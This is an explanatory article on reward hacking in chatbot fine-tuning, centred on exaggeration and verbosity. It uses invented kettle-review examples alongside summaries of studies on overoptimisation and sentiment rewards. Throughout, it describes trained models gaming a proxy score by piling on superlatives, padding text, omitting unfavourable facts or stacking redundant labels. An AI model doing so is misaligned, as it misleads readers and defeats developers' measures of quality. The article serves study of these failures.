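# Exaggeration and Verbosity as Reward Hacking in Review-Writing and Chatbot Fine-Tuning

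## How a chatbot is trained against a learned score

In chatbot training, reward hacking means raising a score without raising the quality it stands for. Developers often fine-tune a chatbot against a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If the reward model scores some property of a text too highly, training tends to put more of that property into the chatbot's answers. This can lead to exaggeration, which is wording stronger than the writer's evidence supports, and verbosity, which is length that adds no information or use for the reader. Researchers have studied verbosity far more than exaggeration, so the evidence on exaggeration is thinner.

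Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short review of an electric kettle and supplies four notes: two weeks of use, boils a litre in about three minutes, the handle stays cool, the lid is stiff. A plain answer might run:

> I have used this kettle for two weeks. It boils a litre in about three minutes and the handle stays cool. The lid is stiff.

An overheated answer to the same prompt:

> This is hands down the best kettle ever made. It boils a litre in a breathtaking three minutes, the handle stays perfectly cool, and it has completely transformed my mornings. The lid is a touch stiff, but you will never want another kettle.

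And a padded one:

> I have now been using this kettle for a total of two weeks. In that time I have found that it boils a litre of water in about three minutes, so you will not wait long for a litre of water. The handle stays cool, which means that it does not get hot. The lid is stiff, and this is something to bear in mind if you are thinking about the lid. Overall, this is a kettle that boils quickly, with a cool handle and a stiff lid.

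Two weeks with one kettle is too little evidence for "best ever made", and the notes contain nothing about anyone's mornings. The padded review contains no false claims, but it uses 88 words to give the four facts that the plain review gives in 25. Much of the extra length is redundancy, the part of verbosity that repeats information already given.

### From a pretrained model to a reward model

A chatbot starts out as a pretrained language model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large pretrained model that was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the name, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

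The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Each answer it writes is called a completion. After this step, the developers also keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model.

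Next they collect preference pairs. The model writes several completions to one prompt, and labellers mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine completions at a time, over roughly 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair records which completion the labeller chose and which they rejected, but not why. The data therefore doesn't show whether a labeller picked the padded kettle review because it looked thorough or because it was accurate.

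The reward model turns these marks into a score. Its designers usually take a language model and replace the output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and completion y. To connect that number to the labellers' choices they use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that people prefer completion A to completion B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

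The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the plain kettle review scores 2.0 and the overheated one 1.2, the gap is 0.8 and the formula predicts that labellers choose the plain review 69% of the time. Fitting the reward model runs this calculation backwards, adjusting the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If 60 labellers in 100 picked the overheated review, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in favour of that review.

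Reward models often mispredict people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a good part of the error reflects disagreement among people.

### Pushing the score up

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes completions to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring completions become more likely. No labeller takes part. The score is now a proxy reward, standing in for the quality that people actually want. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in a form equivalent to this:

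maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy π's completions. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model π_ref. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own completions, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy generates more texts that the reference model would rarely generate. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

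*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for penalising the policy for drifting from its starting model. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model saw in training, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

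The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy's probability of writing a completion is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. The sign ∝ leaves out a normalising constant, Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. No policy can do better because, for any one prompt, the average score minus the penalty equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between a policy and this distribution. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero by matching the distribution exactly.

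Under this formula, a kettle review that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, so training can only amplify habits that the reference model already has to some degree. The relative odds of two reviews are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores, so a smaller β gives the same small bias a larger effect. Actual training only approximates the formula. Developers cannot differentiate the objective directly because text consists of discrete tokens, so they typically use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps.

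Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimise a score because it doesn't train the policy. The model writes n completions, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If one of sixteen kettle reviews opens with "best kettle ever made" and the reward model overrates that phrase, the reader gets that review. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes how far this selection moves the output from the original model with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n is useful to researchers because it is easy to set up and shows what a reward model favours without the complications of a training run.

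Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution above and solve it for the score, which gives r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for both completions in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their scores. The predicted probability of the labellers' choices can then be written in terms of the policy and the reference model alone, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The score is still implicit in the policy's probabilities, and any bias in the pairs can still reach the chatbot.

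In current practice, this procedure is one of several training stages. Lambert places preference training after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning of the kind described above) and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A product review has no such answer, so its style depends heavily on learned preferences.

### Reward-model error, reward hacking and overoptimisation

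A reward model that agrees with labellers 70% of the time makes many mistakes, but most are harmless while it only scores a fixed set of texts. For example, a reward model might add 0.3 to the score of any review containing "life-changing". People rarely use that phrase in kettle reviews, so the error barely lowers the model's accuracy on human-written reviews. But if someone then trains a policy against the score, the policy can learn to put the phrase in every kettle review, because it is easy to produce and raises each review's score by 0.3. Reward hacking is the policy's exploitation of this flaw, which was already in the reward model before the policy was trained.

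Some errors in the learned score reduce the gain from optimisation without making it harmful. Gao and colleagues work through a toy case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking completions with high scores then selects partly for noise, so the expected gain in quality is only a fraction of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the two variances are equal, quality is expected to rise half as much as the score. Harmful errors must have some other structure, and a plausible candidate is an error tied to a feature the policy can produce at will, such as a superlative or an extra paragraph.

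Theorists disagree about where reward hacking begins. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They show that this condition is nearly impossible to satisfy, because across all policies that choose with some randomness, it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, sought a definition that fits practice better. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in this setting is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that base policy achieved. This definition excludes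 scores that were never reasonable proxies and output that is merely mediocre.

The threshold in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition seems too strict for padding. After reinforcement learning, a chatbot may write kettle reviews that are more accurate but also longer, with extra sentences that add nothing. Because the chatbot has improved on balance, this does not count as hacking under their definition, even though part of the rise in score came from filler. It does count under the broader sense, which is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the intended quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also lists verbosity among the surface features through which policies exploit a score, and length is the most common known case.

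Overoptimisation is a narrower term. It describes training in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality improves at first and then falls. A policy can therefore hack a score without overoptimising it, as the padded but more accurate reviews show. Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimised policy improves on the measure even for new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed. The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

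Researchers had documented the pattern in language models by 2020. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers compared summaries from policies optimised to different distances from the supervised model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. One post needed only a calm sentence about a man of 28 who would like to learn gymnastics. A heavily optimised policy instead produced a long tirade about a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, with triple question marks and a plea for help at the end. The summary was both too long and too emotional, though it came from an early reward model and far more optimisation than a developer would normally apply.

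Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the curve two years later. Human labels cost too much for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to label data for smaller proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both improved gold scores. In their set-up, the KL penalty only stopped the process earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and related methods, whose win rates, as judged by GPT-4, also fit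 the reinforcement-learning formula.

Until recently, it was unclear how much preference data is needed to support a given amount of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gain in true reward when the preference data consists of M comparisons. The bound grows like the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. In experiments with M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain fitted the square root of log M very well. Log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns from extra data shrink quickly.

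These later studies all rely on a model to judge "true" quality, which limits what they can show about exaggeration and padding. If the gold model or the GPT-4 judge also rewards length or enthusiasm, a policy that pads and gushes will appear to improve, and the quality curves will turn down later than human ratings would.

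## One kettle review under two biased scores

An example with three possible reviews is enough to reproduce the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, and readers can check the arithmetic by hand. All the numbers are invented, so the example shows how the mechanism works but not how large the effect is in any real chatbot.

This time the reviewer knows only two facts: the kettle boils a litre in three minutes, and the lid is stiff. The policy can write one of three reviews:

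- A: "Boils a litre in three minutes. The lid is stiff."
- E: "It is a kettle."
- C: "The best, fastest, most amazing kettle ever made!"

Review A gives a buyer both facts and has a true quality of 3. The empty review E and the gushing review C give neither, so each has a true quality of 0. Before reinforcement learning, the reference model writes E 69% of the time, A 30% and C 1%.

### A bonus for superlatives

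Suppose the reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 1.5 points for every superlative. A then scores 3 and E scores 0. C contains three superlatives and scores 4.5.

The solution formula from the previous section multiplies each review's reference probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it on their own. For β = 1 the calculation runs:

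| Review | Reference probability | Score | exp(score/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 3 | 20.09 | 6.026 | 79.1% |
| E | 0.69 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.690 | 9.1% |
| C | 0.01 | 4.5 | 90.02 | 0.900 | 11.8% |

Only A has any quality, so the mean true quality is 3 × 0.791, or 2.37. For the reference model it was 0.90. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives the full picture:

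| β | A | E | C | Mean true quality | Mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 32.4% | 4.5% | 1.89 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 79.1% | 9.1% | 11.8% | 2.37 | 2.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 0.3% | 40.0% | 1.79 | 3.59 | 1.87 |
| 0.25 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.21 | 4.40 | 4.12 |

The mean score rises with each row of the table. The last policy writes a useless review 93% of the time, but a developer who watched only the mean score would conclude that it was the best of the five.

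Quality rises at first because E becomes less likely. Between the reference model and β = 1, E's probability falls by about 60 percentage points, while A's rises by 49 and C's by 11. E then has only nine points left, so any further increase in C must come mostly from A. As β shrinks, a review becomes more likely while its score is above the policy's current average score, and less likely once the average has passed it. A scores 3, and the average reaches 3 at a β of about 0.91, where mean quality peaks at 2.38. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies methods that optimise a score while the model is answering, calls such a turning point the hacking threshold.

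The reward model in this example is very good by the usual measures. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.95 over the reference model's output. Among pairs of reviews drawn from the reference model that differ in quality, it ranks 69 in every 70 correctly, because C, which it misjudges, is so rare. The score easily meets the condition that Laidlaw and colleagues set for a reasonable proxy. Optimizing for it still produces a policy worse than the reference model once β falls below about 0.35.

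Under weak optimisation the same bias does little damage. At β = 2 the policy writes C about one time in 22, and the mean quality has more than doubled. Whether C overtakes A depends on C's lead in score divided by β. If the bonus were 1.1 per superlative, C would score 3.3 and its lead would shrink from 1.5 to 0.3, so it would overtake A at a β one-fifth as large. With a bonus below 1, C would never overtake A.

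That last result depends on C having exactly three superlatives, and a real policy can write more. At 0.3 points each, three superlatives earn 0.9, which is too little to outscore A, but a review with eleven superlatives and no facts scores 3.3. A small bias is therefore little assurance by itself when the policy can add the rewarded feature without limit.

### How a rare review comes to dominate

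C starts out thirty times rarer than A, but this does little to keep C from overtaking A, because the reference probability enters the formula only as a multiplier, while the score enters through an exponential. C becomes as likely as A when β falls to about 0.44. If the reference model wrote C one time in a million instead of one time in a hundred, C would be ten thousand times rarer, but β would only have to fall to about 0.12, a little over a quarter of the earlier value.

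A reference probability of exactly zero would still rule a review out, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but language models normally assign some probability to every token.

Training in practice offers a protection that the formula leaves out, because reinforcement learning can only reward reviews that the policy has actually written. If a policy wrote one review for each of about 31,000 prompts, the number used for InstructGPT, it would produce a one-in-a-hundred review about 310 times at its starting probabilities. It would have about a 3% chance of producing a one-in-a-million review even once.

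But a policy could reach C gradually. It could first learn to write "a great kettle", then "the best kettle", then "the best, fastest kettle", as long as each step scores a little more than the last and is common enough to come up once training has reinforced the step before. A well-known teaching example of this kind of path comes from *Generative AI with Large Language Models* (2025), an online course by DeepLearning.AI and AWS with a lesson on reward hacking.

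The example appears in *Week 3 Part 1*, a learner's detailed notes on the lectures. A developer trains a model to be less toxic, using a classifier that scores completions for toxicity. Given the prompt "This product is", the model continues with "complete garbage", which earns a poor score, so training pushes it away from such completions. Yuval, in *Notes from course*, records a middle stage, "okay but not the best", before the model reaches "the most awesome". Huang (2023), in *Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)*, quotes that stage more fully as "the most awesome, most incredible thing ever" and includes a last completion, "Beautiful love and world peace all around", which is not about the product at all.

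The course presents this drift as an illustration, and none of the notes reports a training run that produced it. Its score also differs from the one in the kettle example. A toxicity classifier doesn't measure how good a review is, and a product may really be garbage. Superlatives score well in the lecture because they are so far from abuse, even though no one preferred them. The kettle score includes the review's true quality in full and is wrong only because of the bonus. Both scores lead to praise that the writer has no evidence for.

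### A bonus for length

The second biased score replaces the bonus for superlatives with one of 0.1 points per word. In this example, a padded review, D, takes the place of C. D is A written out four times, so it is 40 words long. A buyer can still find both facts in D but must read each one four times, so its true quality is 1. The reference model writes D 1% of the time. A has ten words and scores 3 + 1 = 4. D scores 1 + 4 = 5, and E, with four words, scores 0.4.

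| β | A | E | D | Mean true quality | Mean score | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.91 | 1.53 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 2.68 | 3.88 | 12.0 |
| 0.25 | 35.5% | 0.0% | 64.5% | 1.71 | 4.65 | 29.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 40.0 |

The pattern is the same, although D scores only 1 point more than A, so β must be smaller (about 0.29) before D is as likely as A. Part of the early growth in length is an improvement. The reference model averages only 6.2 words because it mostly writes "It is a kettle", and a longer review is usually better at that stage. Later growth comes from repetition. A developer could not tell from the average length alone when the growth stops being an improvement.

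The padded policy ends with a mean quality of 1.00, slightly above the reference model's 0.91. So no value of β produces hacking here under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even when nearly every review repeats itself four times.

Each bad review scores well only under its own bias. The length score gives the gushing C just 0.8 for its eight words, and the superlative score gives the padded D only its true quality of 1. A scores much higher in both cases. A test for padding would find nothing wrong with a policy trained on the superlative score.

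It is easy to accidentally write a score that rewards length. walkinglabs' *Extended Practice*, a reinforcement learning tutorial, has students do this deliberately with a short program that awards points for length, lists, bold type and stock phrases such as "Hope this helps". When asked to explain a technical term in one sentence, a model can score higher with a polite, bulleted non-answer than with a one-sentence explanation. The program doesn't measure quality at all, so it is a cruder case than the kettle score, which still ranks A above E.

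### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The penalty lowers a policy's score more when it writes text that the reference model rarely produces. In the superlative example, a policy that wrote only C would have a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the reference model. One that wrote only A would have a divergence of about 1.2. At β = 1, the penalty reduces the all-C policy's score from 4.5 to just below zero, while the all-A policy still scores 1.8. At β = 0.25, the penalties are a quarter as large, and the all-C policy scores higher, with 3.3 against 2.7 for the all-A policy.

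C's score is 4.5 in both cases. The penalty makes C harder to reach but doesn't correct the reward model's error, so it can delay the failure but not remove its cause. It also penalizes unfamiliar text whether the text is good or bad. If the reference model had written A 1% of the time and C 30%, the penalty would have discouraged the honest review.

Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing β. Some training procedures periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In the kettle example, one round at β = 1 gives a mean quality of 2.37. Using that policy as the reference for a second round at β = 1 gives exactly the result in the row for β = 0.5, with a mean quality of 1.79. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the general rule that k rounds are equivalent to dividing β by k. In the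 paper's experiments, the rule held for the reward model's score, but true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β. The formula cannot explain this difference, so the path that training takes evidently matters. Because the kettle table contains only end points, it may understate the quality that resets achieve.

Sources also disagree about what the penalty does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it only stopped the process earlier. They also saw a larger gap between proxy and gold scores with the penalty than without it, so they ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without one. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. The kettle example can't settle this because its policies are exact optima, with only one for each distance, so the penalty can improve only the stopping point. Real training stops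 short of the optimum, so a penalty might make more difference there.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested what happens as β shrinks. It varied 1/β from 0.5 to 2 in a method that leaves the model's weights alone and uses a reward model to steer its choice of each token. At 0.5 there was no sign of hacking. At higher settings the average reward rose, while the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison answers fell below 40%. The experiment can't rule out that GPT-4's own preferences shaped this result. The β in that method also isn't on the same scale as the one in the kettle tables.

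Best-of-n sampling has no β, but increasing n has a similar effect. With the superlative score, the system returns C if any of the n samples is C, and returns E only if all of them are E. The mean quality is therefore 3 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ). It peaks at 2.64 with ten samples, then falls to 1.10 with a hundred and 0.15 with three hundred. This peak exceeds the formula's maximum of 2.38 because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and ignores how far C is ahead. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version, which picks a sample at random but favours those with high scores. When the score is imperfect, its bounds suggest an intermediate strength that balances the expected gain against the error in the score.

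The peak is easy to find in the kettle example because the true quality of every review is known. In practice, a developer has only the score and whatever human ratings the budget allows, and the score does not show that quality peaks at β = 0.91.

*Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, gives a small example of the difficulty. The course includes an exercise in making a summarising model less toxic, with a KL penalty. The learner who wrote the post saw average toxicity fall by 10% but found little improvement in the summaries. One summary gained about 0.6 in reward and ended in a stray ".!". The model seemed to the learner to have mainly learned to exploit the classifier. This is one person's impression of a short classroom exercise, and it depended on reading the summaries.

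### More than one prompt

The kettle example has a single prompt, and the formula treats every prompt separately. If the reward model overrated superlatives only in kettle reviews, the ideal policy would exaggerate only in kettle reviews. A real policy uses one set of network weights to produce all its answers, so an adjustment that makes "best ever made" more likely in a kettle review can also make it more likely in a toaster review, or in a reply to someone asking which of two schools to choose.

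This can spread the damage beyond the cases that the reward model scores wrongly. *RLVF* (2024) addresses the same problem, which it calls overgeneralization, in verbal feedback from users. Its training method separates the prompts a piece of feedback applies to from those it doesn't. An ordinary reward model's score has no label showing where it applies. Spillover can also help, since a policy that learns to state the facts about kettles may do the same for toasters. Experiments on trained chatbots are needed to find out which habits spread and how far.

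## Exaggeration, or stronger words without stronger evidence

Whether a superlative is an exaggeration depends on the writer's evidence. A magazine tester who has measured forty kettles can reasonably write, "This is one of the quietest kettles on sale." The same sentence is an exaggeration if the writer has only ever owned two.

As a formula, the gap between wording and evidence is:

exaggeration = max(0, S − W)

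Here S is how strong the wording is, and W is the strongest wording the evidence warrants. The form comes from *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to measure how much chatbots over-praise their users. Because the result can't fall below zero, an understatement in one sentence doesn't cancel an overstatement in another. Neither S nor W has a natural unit, so people must rate both to get numbers.

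A chatbot hasn't used the kettle it reviews, so its only evidence is what the user supplies and anything relevant it learned in training. For the kettle review, that is little more than a few notes. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical preprint without experiments, proposes a similar standard, that the force of a model's assertions should match the evidence available to it. This standard applies whether or not the model believes anything, because readers treat its sentences as claims, and we can ask whether those claims have support.

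### What exaggeration is not

Positive sentiment is a favourable attitude, which can be expressed without overstatement. "I like this kettle" is positive and claims very little. Strong enthusiasm can also be justified. If the notes recorded fifteen years of daily use without a fault, the evidence would support calling the kettle "astonishingly durable". A developer who trained a chatbot to tone down all strong language would remove justified praise like this as well as exaggeration.

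Vennemeyer and colleagues count only favourable judgements of the user as praise, including judgements of things the user has made. "Great choice of kettle!" praises the user, while "Great kettle!" praises the product. If the user designed the kettle and wants an opinion on it, "Great kettle!" praises both.

Exaggeration differs from overconfidence, which concerns how sure a writer sounds rather than how much the writer claims. "It may be the best kettle ever made" is hedged but still claims far too much after two weeks of use. "It will certainly still work next year" makes a modest claim with too much certainty. DeVilling's examples mostly show overconfidence, such as a chatbot that promises a parcel in three to five business days without access to any shipping data. He also notes that a model can assign well-calibrated probabilities to its answers and still state every answer flatly, so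 readers don't see the uncertainty. Adding "may" or "probably" can fix this, but it doesn't make a superlative less exaggerated.

An exaggeration can also be true. The kettle might be the best ever made, but the reviewer would have no grounds for saying so. A reviewer whose kitchen clock runs slow might report a boiling time of two minutes when the true time is three. That report is false but not exaggerated, because it matches the reviewer's evidence.

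DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and "bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. The superlative bonus in the kettle example fits Frankfurt's description of bullshit, since the bonus for "best ever" is the same whether the kettle is excellent or dreadful. DeVilling also argues that training on human preferences gives a model no incentive towards truth at all, which is too strong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries. After training on those labellers' choices, the model wrote accurate summaries for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, by the researchers' own count, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate reference summaries. The preference-trained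 model achieved this mostly by copying whole sentences from the source, but accuracy clearly affected its reward.

### Three hard cases

A reviewer can verify the superlative "the cheapest in the shop". If the shop sells six kettles and the reviewer read all six price tags, the evidence fully supports the wording. If the reviewer read only two, the claim is an exaggeration, even if it turns out to be right. A program that counts superlatives would treat the two reviews alike.

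Suppose a shop owner asks for kettle copy with plenty of hype, and the chatbot writes "Your mornings will never be the same." The wording is stronger than the evidence supports, so it is exaggeration by the definition above, but it is not reward hacking, because the owner asked for hype. It is simpler to define exaggeration by the evidence and use the purpose of the text to decide whether it is a fault than to say that advertising warrants stronger wording. If it did, an advertisement that followed its brief could hardly ever exaggerate, which seems wrong. The owner's request also covers only tone. It doesn't permit false claims, such as a boiling time of one minute when the notes give three.

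The third case is a furious review: "The worst kettle in human history. The lid has ruined my life." The only evidence is a stiff lid, so this is as much an exaggeration as "best kettle ever made." A reward for positive sentiment would discourage it, but a reward for vivid or emphatic language might encourage it. A developer who looks for exaggeration only in glowing reviews will miss it in negative ones.

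### Why superlatives are easy to exploit

A policy can add a superlative in one or two words without changing the rest of the review. "Best ever" fits a kettle, a toaster or a hotel equally well, and no labeller can check it, because nobody has tried them all. A fact is harder to add, since the policy can truthfully write "boils a litre in three minutes" only if the notes include that figure. A labeller who has the notes can check it.

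The KL penalty is a weak defence here because phrases such as "the best" are already fairly common in reviews, so a small error in the reward model can make them much more common. Suppose the reference model uses the phrase in one kettle review in 20, and the reward model overrates any review that contains it by 0.3 points. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by exp(0.3/β). At β = 0.1 about half of its reviews contain the phrase, and at β = 0.05 about 95% do. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier kettle tables.

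A reviewer with four notes runs out of facts after four sentences but can keep adding superlatives, as in the earlier example, which has eleven. Whether the extra superlatives raise the score depends on how much credit the reward model gives each one. It might give full credit to the first and almost none to the fifth.

### What a sentiment classifier rewards

Sentiment classifiers, which are networks trained to predict whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, show how much the shape of the reward matters. Several research groups have used one as a reward because it takes little compute and needs no new labels. The classifier outputs a probability that the text is positive, which researchers turn into a reward in different ways.

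Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "positive". *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) used p itself for texts that the classifier calls negative and 1 + p for texts that it calls positive. Here is what the two formulas give for the same probabilities:

| Probability of "positive" | Log odds | p, or 1 + p if positive |
|---|---|---|
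| 30% | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.999 |

Under the second formula, most of the reward comes from moving a review from negative to positive. Making a clearly favourable review even more favourable adds almost nothing. Log odds, however, have no upper limit, and going from 90% to 99.9% adds more than twice as much reward as going from 60% to 90%. A policy trained on log odds is therefore still rewarded for adding a fourth superlative if it makes the classifier slightly more confident.

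Neither formula measures whether praise is deserved. The classifier doesn't compare the review with the kettle notes, so it can't distinguish supported claims from invented ones. It would probably also give a review a lower score for mentioning the stiff lid, since complaints are typical of negative reviews. A policy could then raise its score by leaving out the lid, which would make the review misleading even if every remaining sentence were sober and accurate.

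#### Sentiment-tuned text

The early experiments with such rewards provide more evidence about positivity than about exaggeration. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its score to train a version of GPT-2 that continued excerpts from books. When they let the model move further from its starting point, its score rose and its text became less natural. They expected incoherent text if they removed the KL penalty, which limits that movement.

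They also trained a policy on about 5,000 human choices, in which labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Labellers then compared the two policies on 1,024 excerpts and preferred the one trained on human choices 77% of the time. So the classifier's scores differed noticeably from people's judgements of positive text, which is not surprising, since it learned from product reviews and had to score fiction. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the comparison somewhat favours the human-trained policy, because the same company's labellers made both the training choices and the final comparisons. The labels were also noisy. The researchers agreed with the company's labellers on the most positive continuation only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

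One of their examples shows why this is only indirect evidence on exaggeration. The policy has to continue a story in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station. Somebody smiles in all three continuations sampled from the human-trained policy. The text is cheerful, but it doesn't overstate anything, because fiction doesn't have to match any evidence.

The film-review task that Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO is closer to product reviews. They gave a version of GPT-2 the opening of a review from the film site IMDb and trained it to continue in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to choose the better completion in each preference pair. They did 22 training runs with DPO and competing methods, and compared the classifier's score and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest score for any given divergence.

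In that task the classifier was the true reward by design, because the aim was to compare optimisation methods and an exact measure makes that easier. But this meant the evaluation could not count exaggeration as an error. If a review opened with a complaint about the plot and ended by calling the film a masterpiece, the ending would count as a success. Testing whether superlatives in particular drove the scores would require scoring pairs of reviews that differed only in their superlatives, and neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Rafailov and colleagues report such a test.

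#### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI company Conjecture about language models that keep returning to the same outputs, retells an anecdote heard from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the Ziegler paper. The post presents its version as "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered every story it received towards a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

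A plausible explanation is that the classifier scored weddings as more clearly positive than other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for almost any story. "Best ever" would similarly raise a product review's score, whatever the product. The wedding stories are not exaggerations, for the same reason that the smiling policeman is not.

The evidence is limited. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate the behaviour further. The post includes no sample of the text and no measure of how often weddings appeared.

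### A model that piled up emotion words

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents stacking much more thoroughly, though in lists of labels instead of prose. The researchers trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video. The model can use any emotion words, so the scoring allows for synonyms by grouping related words using emotion wheels, which are diagrams that arrange emotions by similarity. The model's list is then compared with a human-made one.

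Lian and colleagues used this metric as the reward, and the trained model tended to produce long lists full of redundant emotion words. This happened because repeating an emotion in different words did not lower the score, while every additional word was another chance to match the human list. Lian and colleagues call the result reward hacking.

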